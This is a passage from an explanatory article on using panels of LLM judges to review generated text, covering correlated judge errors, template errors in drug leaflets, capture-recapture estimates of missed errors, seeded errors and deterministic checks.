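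A panel can still be more accurate than its average judge, even if it is no better than its best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was clearly better than a judge chosen at random. The 32-judge panel also beat its average member on every dataset, by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points.

A company rarely knows in advance which judge is best. In Verga and colleagues' tests, the best panel member was Haiku on two tasks, Command R on one and GPT-3.5 on one. Finding the best judge requires correct labels for the company's own kind of text. Without them, a small panel protects the company against choosing a poor judge. If pharmacists have already graded a few hundred leaflets, the company can use those grades to compare the panel with its best member, which may well be just as good or better.

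### Voting rules that allow for correlation

A simple majority vote counts near-duplicate judges as separate opinions. Suppose judges A and B always give the same verdict and are right 70% of the time, while judge C errs independently of them and is right 80% of the time. Whenever C disagrees, A and B outvote it, although C is right in 63% of those cases. The panel is therefore right only 70% of the time, so using C alone would be more accurate.

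Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy would not solve this. Under the standard weights for independent judges, two votes from 70%-accurate judges still outweigh one from an 80%-accurate judge.

Kohli tested two established weighting methods of this kind, including one that used the correct labels to estimate each judge's accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A method that also used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but it did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

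*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that a method that assumes judges are independent can keep making errors at a fixed rate however many judges are added, even if each judge is better than chance. In the paper's example, the judges vote almost as a block on one class of texts, and sometimes the whole block is wrong. A method that assumes independence counts the block's agreement as overwhelming evidence for its verdict. A method that accounts for how the judges depend on each other uses the agreement itself to identify the class, and its error rate falls towards zero as the panel grows.

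The proof uses an idealised pattern of dependence, but in practice users would have to estimate the pattern from data. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that their method outperformed the classical ones on three real tasks: judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach that needs no correct labels. It looks for several hidden causes that make judges' scores rise and fall together, and treats one as the quality of the text and the others as distractions, such as length or style. In a test on reviews of scientific papers, one of these distractions was associated with longer reviews.

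The researchers combined 11 to 20 small open models and tested the method on six sets of graded text. Its average error was 13% lower than majority voting's and 17% lower than simple averaging's. The largest improvement over majority voting was 26.8%, on a set of chatbot answers, where the improvement over averaging was only 9%. The small judges in this test may have differed from one another more than leading models do, which would leave more for the method to correct.

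The method's main weakness is that it can mistake a strong shared error for quality, because Zhao and colleagues assume by default that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. A small set of human grades can guard against this, as the researchers suggest.

### Different models, prompts and evidence

Better voting rules can use only the information the judges already provide. To get more information, the company needs judges whose errors are less alike.

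Using different models helps most when the models have different biases. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from each of four older model families favored answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A panel with one judge from each family would dilute that bias, but it would not remove errors that the families share. Errors can be as correlated between companies as within them. In Kohli's study, the average correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

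Choosing judges by their errors works better than choosing them by brand. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and allowed up to two replacements. In every case they found a panel that was more accurate and more diverse, with accuracy gains of 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy improved because weaker judges that erred on different items replaced strong judges that shared the same errors. However, the researchers used the correct labels to choose the new panels and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new texts.

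Changing the prompt seems to help less. When Kohli reworded the instructions or reversed the order of the labels, the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges had to reason step by step before answering, it fell to 1.94. But every judge received the same prompt in each test, so these results don't cover panels whose judges receive different prompts.

Li and colleagues came closer by replacing one judge's answers with the answers it gave when the options were in a different order. This barely changed the panel's diversity on average. Neither study tested prompts that give judges different jobs, such as checking doses and looking for missing warnings.

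Changing the evidence can have a much larger effect on verdicts. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each grade written exam answers at three levels of reasoning effort. On 12 questions, Lin removed parts of the marking guide and measured the reliability coefficient for a single judge.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Reliability of one judge |
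|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed marking criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the official answer also raised scores by an average of 7% of full marks. Using much more expensive judges made no noticeable difference when they had the full guide.

Lin had no human grades, and every judge saw the same evidence, so the experiment shows that good evidence makes judges more consistent but does not show that different evidence makes their errors more independent. Different evidence probably would have that effect. For example, a script that compares each dose in a leaflet with a database does not rely on a language model's reading, so it should catch some errors that every LLM judge overlooks, though it would miss confusing sentences that most of them would notice.

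Even a crude program can therefore be useful on a panel. Zhao and colleagues added eight simple programs to a panel of LLM judges, choosing them by how much they improved accuracy on a sample of human-graded answers.

Two equally accurate checks with unrelated errors have an effective number of 2. The nine models on Kohli's main dataset had an effective number of 2.18, so one LLM judge and one equally accurate check of a different kind could give the company nearly as much information as nine LLM judges.

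## How a repeated template error escapes every reviewer

A *template error* is a fault that enters many texts because they share a template, prompt or source. Suppose the drug company's leaflet template contains three:

- The fixed text on storage reads "Store below 30°C", but most of the medicines need to stay below 25°C.
- The warnings refer readers to section 5 for side effects, which are in section 4.
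- Every leaflet opens with the same two sentences of reassurance about starting a new medicine.

An LLM judge reads each leaflet in a new session. It also sees the approved information on use, dose, warnings and side effects, because the generator fills in those parts. The storage section is fixed text, so nobody thought to give the judge the approved storage conditions.

| Fault | How it looks in a single leaflet | What the judge does |
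|---|---|---|
| Storage temperature | A plausible figure, with nothing to check it against | Makes no complaint |
| Section number | A small slip in a good leaflet | Lists the slip and gives a B |
| Repeated opening | Two harmless sentences | Makes no complaint |

All 1,000 leaflets pass with all three faults. Adding judges would change little if they read the leaflets one at a time with the same information.

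### Errors that no judge can check

The judge's prompt would be the same if 30°C were the right temperature, so the verdict cannot depend on whether the temperature is correct. Kumar and colleagues connect this limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that processing cannot recover a distinction the input does not contain. In their tests, even an expensive judge did not make up for a missing source.

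A judge model may have learned the storage temperature of ibuprofen from a real leaflet in its training data, but that data won't include a leaflet for a medicine that came out last month. Judges can therefore have a small chance of catching the same template error in some leaflets and no chance in others.

### Small faults in every leaflet

A grade of B is fair for a leaflet with one wrong section number. But suppose the same error appears in all 1,000 leaflets in a company's range, each leaflet reaches 2,000 patients, and 1% of them give up looking for the side effects. That is 20 patients per leaflet and 20,000 across the range. The company would probably stop printing over a fault that affected 20,000 patients, but no judge grades the whole range. If the pipeline acts only on the grades, nobody adds up the judge's 1,000 reports of the error.

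*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that LLM judges tended to overrate altered documents that looked much like the originals but contained serious errors.

Long lists of rules seem to make judges more lenient. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judge models check 500 conversations between people and AI systems against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The judges checked each rule in a separate request and also checked all 57 in a single request.

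A parent asked an AI system whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the system suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules. On the project's website, Liao and colleagues describe another case, in which an AI system told a slightly drunk person to take the wheel from a drunker driver. The judge GPT-OSS-120B called this a violation of the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given only that rule, but with the full set it reasoned that the advice encouraged safety.

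Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, almost always towards leniency. Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's verdict on the whole ruleset with the verdict that its separate checks implied. The two verdicts conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the ruleset had two rules, and in 40% to 80% when it had all 57.

Some of that rise would happen even if the judges were no more lenient. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of independent checks and makes 57 checks per conversation, it will report at least one false violation in 44% of conversations (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). The conflict rate may therefore overstate how many real violations the judges missed. This effect does not explain the changes on individual rules, although the study had no correct answers to show which conflicting verdicts were right.

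Requiring a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict made three judges more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B to make its overall verdicts agree with its verdicts on individual rules, and its conflict rate on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. Rewriting the rules with explicit priorities and exemptions also helped.

If the company's judge checks storage as one item in a long rubric, it may be lenient about that item in every leaflet, because the rubric never changes. Separately checking the items where errors are most dangerous would be a sensible precaution, though it would produce more false alarms.

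### Why average detection rates mislead

Suppose a test shows that a reviewer catches 49% of errors on average. If five reviewers each had an independent 49% chance of catching any given error, all five would miss only 0.51⁵, or about 3.5%, of errors.

But errors are not equally easy to catch. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of the errors with probability 0.6 and the other 20% with probability 0.05. The average is still 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49, but the share that all five miss is now

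0.8 × 0.4⁵ + 0.2 × 0.95⁵ = 0.008 + 0.155 = 0.163

That is 16.3%, almost five times the prediction from the average rate.

| Reviewers | Missed, predicted from the average rate | Missed, with unequal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 26% | 31% |
| 3 | 13% | 22% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 20 | Almost none | 7% |

The early reviewers find most of the easy errors, so the later ones add less and less. After five reviewers, 95% of the errors still in the text are hard ones. The company would need about 34 reviewers to reach the 3.5% that a calculation from the average rate gives for five.

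An estimate based on the average detection rate understates how many errors escape every reviewer when some errors are harder to catch than others. If each reviewer has a chance p of catching an error, the probability that n independent reviewers all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For two or more reviewers, this curve bends upwards, so its average over easy and hard errors is higher than its value at the average p.

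The reviewers in this example never confer, and each one's chance of catching a given error doesn't depend on whether the others catch it. But their misses have a correlation of 0.19 across all errors because they find the same errors hard. The five reviewers are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of judges. Shared difficulty may also account for some of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong.

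Templates make the average even less informative, because one error can count 1,000 times. Suppose the judge flags the wrong section number in all 1,000 leaflets and also catches 49 of 100 unrelated errors. Its detection rate is 1,049 out of 1,100, or 95%. Counting each distinct error once gives 50 out of 101, or about 50%. Neither figure includes the storage temperature error, because nobody knows the temperature is wrong.

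### Rare complaints and no complaints

Suppose five judges read every leaflet, and each has a 5% chance of questioning the storage temperature. If the chances are independent, the complaints will be spread over the 1,000 leaflets roughly like this:

| Judges who complain | Leaflets |
|---|---|
| None | 774 |
| One | 204 |
| Two | 21 |
| Three or more | 1 |

A majority vote would stop about one leaflet. Someone reading the reviews leaflet by leaflet would mostly find no complaints, and occasionally a single one that is easy to dismiss. But across all the leaflets, reviewers made about 250 complaints about the same sentence.

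Pooling reviews finds nothing when each review has no chance of detecting the error. If the judges have neither the storage conditions nor any memory of the medicines, neither 5,000 nor 50,000 reviews will produce a complaint about the temperature, which is the same result a correct sentence would get.

The figures in the table also depend on each leaflet giving a judge a new chance to notice the error, which may not happen when the sentence never changes. An average detection rate of 5% could mean that every model notices the error in one leaflet out of 20, or that one model in 20 always notices it and the rest never do. In the second case, a panel of five randomly chosen models has a 77% chance of containing none that notices the error, however many leaflets they read. If none does, the company would need different models or better information.

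False complaints accumulate in the same way, because a judge that wrongly flags a sentence can flag it in every leaflet. Many complaints about one sentence are therefore only a reason to check it. Checking takes little work, because one check settles the matter for all 1,000 leaflets.

### Judges that are wrong in the same places

Mixing different kinds of judges would solve much of the problem if they missed different errors, but Rao and Callison-Burch found little sign that they do. LLM judges almost always repeated the confident errors of Jev, a decision model. In the same test with a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the LLM judges repeated its most confident errors in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with 47.9% expected if errors were independent. More reasoning did not help either. At high effort, the LLM judges repeated 97.2% of Jev's confident errors, slightly more than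 at their default settings.

Shared errors limit the value of a *cascade*, in which a cheap judge grades every text and passes only the ones it is unsure about to a more expensive judge. The cheap judge's confident errors never reach the second judge, which would have repeated most of them anyway. The best cascade with Jev first and an inexpensive LLM judge second was only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Even that figure overstates the gain, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the test data to choose the cut-off for unsure cases.

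The rubric may have caused some of the shared errors. On a set of learner essays, human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the three LLM judges each did so in at most about 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. They call this explanation exploratory, and it does not fit the Decider, which in one configuration was about as accurate on these essays as the human raters. If the explanation is right for the other judges, the gap in the rubric worked much like a template error, since every judge read the same criteria for every essay.

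*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looked at what causes unanimous mistakes among four models from different families. On six of 198 difficult science questions, all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of those answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four errors came from a convention or rule of thumb that the models shared. Four cases are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but they suggest that unanimous errors have a common cause.

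A judge can also rely so heavily on the rubric that the text barely affects its verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier that predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric alone. Some requirements are harder to meet than others, which could explain this result, so the researchers also gave the judge pairs of medical answers, one written to satisfy a requirement and one to violate it. The verdict reversed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer and reversed the requirement, the verdict changed in 17% or 32% of cases, depending on which model had written the answers.

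The judge in these tests was Qwen 2.5, a small 2024 model with 7 billion parameters, and current judges would probably do much better. Another small model wrote the reversed versions, so some pairs may not have been true opposites, although the researchers checked them. Still, a judge with this bias would be a poor choice for checking leaflets made from a template, because if it tends to pass the item on storage whatever the leaflet says, it will pass that item in all 1,000 leaflets.

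### Whether peer reviews repeat the same criticisms

Scientific peer review provides evidence on whether reviewers who use language models still find different faults. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used GPT-6 Luna to list the problems that each review raised and to match those that appeared in more than one review of the same paper. Gusev defines the overlap between two reviews as

overlap = problems in both reviews / problems in the shorter list

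If one review raises five problems, another raises eight, and they have one in common, the overlap is 20%.

At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 reviews to 21.3% in the 2027 reviews. A third review of a paper is still worth having, but it found 5.46 problems that the first two had missed, about a tenth fewer than the 6.12 it found a year earlier.

Gusev also used a detector of machine-generated text. In the 2026 and 2027 reviews, two flagged reviews overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Across five journal sources, the difference was 5.4 points.

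Gusev tested whether similar wording makes machine-written criticisms easier to match by having a model polish or rewrite pairs of old human reviews without changing their points. Overlap rose by less than one percentage point. Gusev also tested whether the detector picks out people who raise common criticisms anyway, by applying it to reviews from before ChatGPT. The reviews with the highest detector scores did not overlap noticeably more than the others.

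Language models probably don't explain the whole increase. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose in 2027, and if it had risen only that much for all pairs, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Some unflagged reviewers may have used a model in ways the detector cannot identify. The overlap figures also come from a language model, and three other models gave similar trends but could make the same mistakes.

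Reviews written entirely by models overlap too. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The average overlap was 21.0% between two AI reviewers and 3.1% between two human reviewers. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms each, which may have pushed them towards the same obvious problems. They also shared weaknesses that the human reviewers did not have, such as losing track of material spread over several files.

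Overlap isn't necessarily bad, since two reviewers may both have found a real and important problem. About a quarter of the AI criticisms in this study were about issues no human had raised. But the results suggest that a company worried about problems every judge misses should add a human reviewer rather than another model.

The problem could get worse if developers train new reviewers on the output of old ones. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) tested two rounds of such training and found that the reviewers' ratings bunched together and their reviews of the same paper became more alike. The tests used only one family of models.

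### How generators produce recurring forms

Someone at the drug company wrote the template that gave every leaflet the same opening. Language models also develop recurring forms without one.

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for repeated sentence patterns by replacing each word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" become the same sequence: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. The researchers call a sequence that recurs often a *syntactic template*.

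Shaib and colleagues found that the models they tested used templates more than human writers did. When the open model OLMo-7B summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained at least one common six-word template, and changing the temperature made almost no difference. The researchers found 76% of the templates in model-written text in the models' training data, compared with 35% of those in human-written text. OLMo had learned its templates by the first saved training checkpoint, and later fine-tuning did not remove them.

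Different models also produce similar content. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

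Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request will be somewhat alike. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Human answers to the same requests would show how much of the effect is peculiar to models, but nobody has collected them.

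The critics still found repetition when they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared it to a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so the company might reduce repetition in its leaflets without changing models.

Some recurring patterns are common to many models, and others are specific to one model family. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that one Spanish phrase for turning a story in a new direction appeared in the output of all 20 models tested. *Antislop* (2025) found that overused words and phrases were more alike within model families than between them. Adding a second generator would therefore remove some repetition, but not all.

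A repeated template is hard to see in a single text. *SlopBench* (2026) points out that an answer can be correct, safe and preferred by readers and still sound mass-produced, so the benchmark compares each opening with the same model's other answers to the task. A fresh review is isolated to keep earlier verdicts from influencing the judge, but this also leaves the judge with no other texts to compare, so it can't see the repetition.

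Judges have trouble even with signs that are visible in a single text. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked professional editors which news articles and answers read as "slop", a term for generic, low-quality AI writing. GPT-5 found 12% of the texts the editors labelled as slop, and two other models found 8%. But the editors hardly agreed with one another (kappa between −0.12 and 0.11), so the models had no clear standard to match.

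More specific instructions may help. *DoGBench* (2026) had a judge look for low-information prose in software documentation. The judge flagged 3.2% of submissions when given a general instruction and 7.6% when given a prompt that listed specific patterns, such as redundant paraphrases and formulaic contrasts. Some of the extra flags could be false alarms, since there were no human labels to check them against. A prompt can also list only the patterns that someone has already noticed.

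### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tested the leaflet scenario directly. To do so, researchers would plant an error in a template, generate many texts from it, run them through a review pipeline, and compare the result with that for the same error planted in a single text. The claim that template errors escape whole panels is therefore inferred from experiments on separate texts. There is good evidence that judges miss errors they cannot check and often fail on the same cases, but it is not known how often this lets a template error through a working pipeline.

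The closest real case happened by accident. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) studied whether judges could tell true answers from false ones in Turkish and English. Language models wrote the Turkish answers. One setting limited both the judges' verdicts and one model's answers to five tokens, which was enough for a verdict of "A" or "B" but cut the false answers down to a few words.

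The damaged answers created a false gap between Turkish and English. One judge, GLM, chose the true answer in about 64% of the Turkish pairs and 96% of the English ones, and the gap persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 pairs to 500. Ballı attributed it to how the judges split Turkish words into tokens, and an experiment that changed which model wrote the answers seemed to confirm this. The explanation was wrong, and the gap disappeared once Ballı raised the length limit. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers.

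The judges in that study had to choose between two answers and had no way to report that one was cut short. If Ballı had asked them to list faults, they might have noticed this at once, because an answer that stops after a few words is an obvious fault, unlike a storage temperature that is five degrees too high.

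## How to estimate and find what every reviewer missed

Ballı found that fault by reading the answers, but the drug company can't read 1,000 leaflets closely. It can estimate how many errors its reviewers have missed and search for those errors without rereading every leaflet.

### Estimating missed errors from overlap

Suppose two reviewers separately check the same batch of leaflets. Reviewer A finds 20 errors and reviewer B finds 15, including 12 that A also found. Together they found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors.

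A found 12 of B's 15 errors, or 80%. If A also finds 80% of all errors, A's 20 errors imply a total of 20 / 0.8 = 25, so about 2 remain. The general formula is

total errors ≈ (errors A found × errors B found) / errors both found = 20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Statisticians call this method *capture-recapture*, and it comes from biology. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) traces it to Petersen, who estimated fish numbers in 1896, and Lincoln, who estimated waterfowl numbers in 1930. A biologist catches, marks and releases some fish, then later counts the marked fish in a new catch. If most of the new catch is marked, the population is probably small. In the leaflet example, the errors A found are the marked fish, and the errors B found are the new catch.

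The mathematician George Pólya proposed the same formula for proofreaders in the 1970s. Klazar (2025) proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that its estimate is usually close to the true number when the proofreaders are independent and the text contains many errors. The guarantee is too loose to be informative for a text with only 25 errors.

For small numbers, statisticians prefer a version by Chapman:

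total errors ≈ (20 + 1)(15 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = 24.8

The variance formula in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) gives a 95% interval of about 21 to 28 total errors for this example. The reviewers have already found 23, so between zero and five remain if the method's assumptions hold.

Suppose the leaflets also contain ten errors that neither reviewer can detect, perhaps because neither has the approved storage conditions. A still finds 20 errors and B finds 15, with 12 found by both. The estimate stays at 25, but the leaflets now contain 35 errors, including 12 that neither reviewer found.

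### How the estimate goes wrong

The calculation relies on four assumptions:

- The reviewers are independent, so B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed.
- Both reviewers read the same version of the text.
- Every error they report is real.
- The company can tell when two complaints describe the same error.

Independence usually fails because some errors are easier to find than others. In the earlier example, each reviewer caught 60% of the easy errors and 5% of the hard ones. With 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, two reviewers find 49 each on average and share about 29, so the formula estimates a total of 83. Together they have found 69 different errors, which suggests that 14 remain, but the actual number is 31.

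Other failures push the estimate up. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on plain language, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they miss almost nothing. Poor matching has the same effect. If the company overlooks four of the 12 matches in the original example, the estimate rises from 25 to 37.5.

False complaints also inflate the estimated total, because the other reviewer is unlikely to repeat them. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, tested this on computer code by comparing a text search with a complete record of the items it was meant to find. Only 81.8% of the search's matches were real, and capture-recapture gave 1.22 times the true number, the factor expected from the algebra (1 / 0.818 = 1.22).

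An *odds ratio* can express how strongly the reviewers' findings depend on each other. It is 1 if they are independent and higher if they tend to find the same errors. Rearranging a formula from El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, gives

missed errors ≈ odds ratio × (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

In the example, the number of missed errors is the odds ratio × 8 × 3 / 12, or twice the odds ratio. If the reviewers are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and they have missed 2 errors. The ten undetectable errors correspond to an odds ratio of 6. The company cannot determine the right value from the two reviews, because calculating the odds ratio requires the number of missed errors. It could, however, try several values and report a range.

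If reviewers tend to find the same errors, the usual estimate of how many they all missed becomes a minimum. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with three AI reviewers screening 1,000 submissions for acceptable papers. Experts see only the 200 papers that at least one reviewer recommends, and they accept 120. Among the accepted papers that reviewer 3 did not recommend, reviewers 1 and 2 each found 30 alone and 6 together. Under this assumption, all three reviewers missed at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers, so together they found at most 120 of 270, or 44%. Without an assumption about how the reviewers' findings are related, their share could be anything from 13% to 100%.

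This weakness matters for LLM judges, which often make the same mistakes. Gusev found that peer reviews of the same paper increasingly raise the same problems. The extra overlap would lower the capture-recapture estimate of missed problems, even if reviewers had only become more alike.

The calculation can fail without any sign in its output. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate the number of AI agent actions missing from every log. In one simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the system's final state. The 95% intervals then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although they were barely wider than before.

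Theodoro also ran a live test in which outages hit two logs at once. After excluding 23 runs for technical problems, Theodoro had 277 left, and estimates from the two logs contained the true count in only 10 of them. When Theodoro added a record of the system's final state, which the outages did not affect, the estimates contained the true count in 269. For the drug company, this suggests comparing an LLM judge with a pharmacist or a database check rather than with another LLM judge.

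### From software inspection to language models

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Takamatsu and colleagues describe the early work. Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs applied the method to 13 reviews of software requirements and designs, but they did not know how many defects the documents contained. Briand and colleagues later had professionals inspect four requirements documents containing 15 to 29 known defects. The researchers had put back real defects that people had made earlier, so they could compare the estimates with the actual number.

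El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections by two people under 48 sets of conditions. Chapman's version of the capture-recapture estimator was the best guide to whether a second inspection was worthwhile, and using it led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. But Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, argue that researchers must also test the method on naturally occurring defects, because a document with a known number of defects may not be typical.

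Theodoro describes two recent uses with language models. VSAT, which Hirashima published in 2026, estimates how complete an LLM security audit of a web application is. The model audits the application through several "lenses", and VSAT treats each one as a separate catch. VSAT may overestimate the number of undiscovered weaknesses if the lenses target different problems, and would underestimate it if there are weaknesses the model cannot detect through any lens. In the other project, LLM judges searched for wrong labels in a dataset. The intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count of the errors found.

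A related calculation limits what one more review can add. Chang and Zhang show that if k reviewers are interchangeable, the next one will find on average no more new items than

items that only one reviewer found / k

This rule is well suited to repeated runs of one model. Snyk, which sells a security scanner, had a language model review the same code five times. The model reported 161 problems that the scanner did not report, and 80 of them appeared in only one run. A sixth run would add at most 16 new problems on average (80 / 5), though some of these may be false alarms.

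### Random audits

Chang and Zhang conclude that, without assumptions about the reviewers, estimating how much they missed requires checking a random sample of the items they did not flag. In their example, experts would need to read 192 of the 800 papers that nobody recommended to estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, with 95% confidence.

The drug company could ask pharmacists to check a random sample of the leaflets that passed. If they check 300 and find no bad ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed leaflets are bad. The pharmacists need information that the LLM judges lacked, or they may miss the same errors.

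An audit is especially good for finding template errors. The storage temperature is wrong in most leaflets, so a pharmacist who checks just ten against the approved storage conditions will almost certainly find the error. If only one leaflet had a wrong dose, the sample would probably not include it.

### Seeded errors

The company can also plant errors and see how many its judge finds. If it plants 40 and the judge finds 30, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 86% (Wilson method).

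This rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. If the judge finds 15 real errors in the same leaflets, the total is about 15 / 0.75 = 20, so 5 remain. Using the ends of the interval instead gives about 2 and 10 remaining. This is a form of capture-recapture, with planted errors in place of marked animals, and it works only if real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If the judge finds just 30% of real errors, there are about 50 in total and 35 remain.

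Planted errors that are easy to find therefore make a reviewer's catch rate look too high, and the Wilson interval does not correct for this. Planting more of them only makes the misleading rate look more precise. In Tsui's tests, for example, models that could often correct planted errors caught few of their own real ones.

A fairer test uses mistakes that pharmacists or patients have reported in earlier leaflets. The company should plant them in copies of correct leaflets, record their positions, and have the judge review both the altered and unchanged copies under its usual instructions. If the judge flags the same passage in both, the flag isn't evidence that it detected the planted error.

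The share of errors a judge catches may also depend on how many the leaflet contains. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues found in *MultiVulnBench* that language models detected security flaws almost perfectly when a file contained only one, but missed many more as the number of flaws grew. A test with one seed per leaflet could therefore overstate how well a judge would do on a leaflet with several faults. Snyk warns that models may stop after reporting one example of a repeated fault, so some seeds should appear more than once.

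To test for template errors, the company should plant a fault in the template and generate a set of leaflets from it. It should count the fault as one seed, however many leaflets contain it. Otherwise, one easy-to-spot template error could dominate the detection rate.

Using real errors that reviewers have already found avoids planting artificial ones but creates another bias. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (2026) measured eight model versions against 154 confirmed problems in a software team's work. Any problem that nobody had found was missing from the list, so overlooking it did not lower the models' detection rates.

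### Deterministic checks

A deterministic check is a program that follows fixed rules and gives the same answer every time. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared a set of these checks with an LLM reviewer, a recent model that they asked to list every problem it could find. They planted 27 defects, one at a time, in material for medical research papers.

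| Type of defect | Planted | Found by checks | Found by LLM reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers that don't add up or match | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusions that go beyond the study | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting guidelines | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Style and generated code | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 27 | 11 |

The checks also raised none of these alarms on the clean versions. But Nam and colleagues planted only types of defect they had written checks for, so the perfect score does not show how many errors the checks would find in ordinary papers. They also planted some of the same defects in all three papers, so the 27 defects were less varied than the number suggests.

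The LLM reviewer read only the text of the paper, so it could not see the defects in the analysis code or the bibliography file. Other defects broke style rules that a general reviewer would not regard as errors, such as a limit on dashes. Outside the style and code category, the reviewer found 9 of 13 defects.

Fixed rules can be wrong too. On one of the papers, a check reported that an adjustment was missing when the researchers had made it. The check was written for tables that group people by exposure, but this study's table grouped them by outcome.

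An LLM reviewer can do much better when it sees all the evidence and knows the rules. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) used 112 argument graphs, which are diagrams of how the statements in a text support or attack one another. They planted four kinds of structural defect, such as a missing field or a loop in which claims support each other. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed each graph three times and caught 96% to 100% of the defects of each kind in at least one review.

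But the model also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of them changed between runs. With a similar rate of false alarms, a judge reviewing 960 good leaflets and 40 bad ones would reject about 94 of the good ones, even if it caught every bad one. A program that checked the same graph rules made no such errors and took about a millisecond, while the model took nearly three seconds.

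The graphs had a field for the type of argument, but the rules did not list the permitted values. When a model generated new graphs, it entered unsuitable values in 24 of 112. The program and the LLM reviewer both missed this problem because neither had a criterion for checking the values.

The drug company's storage temperature presents a similar problem. A program could compare the temperature in every leaflet with the approved information, but only if somebody thought to include storage conditions in the check. Programs are better for checking doses, section numbers and other facts with a definite answer, while an LLM judge is more useful for finding confusing explanations and faults that nobody predicted.

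### Reviewing the whole set

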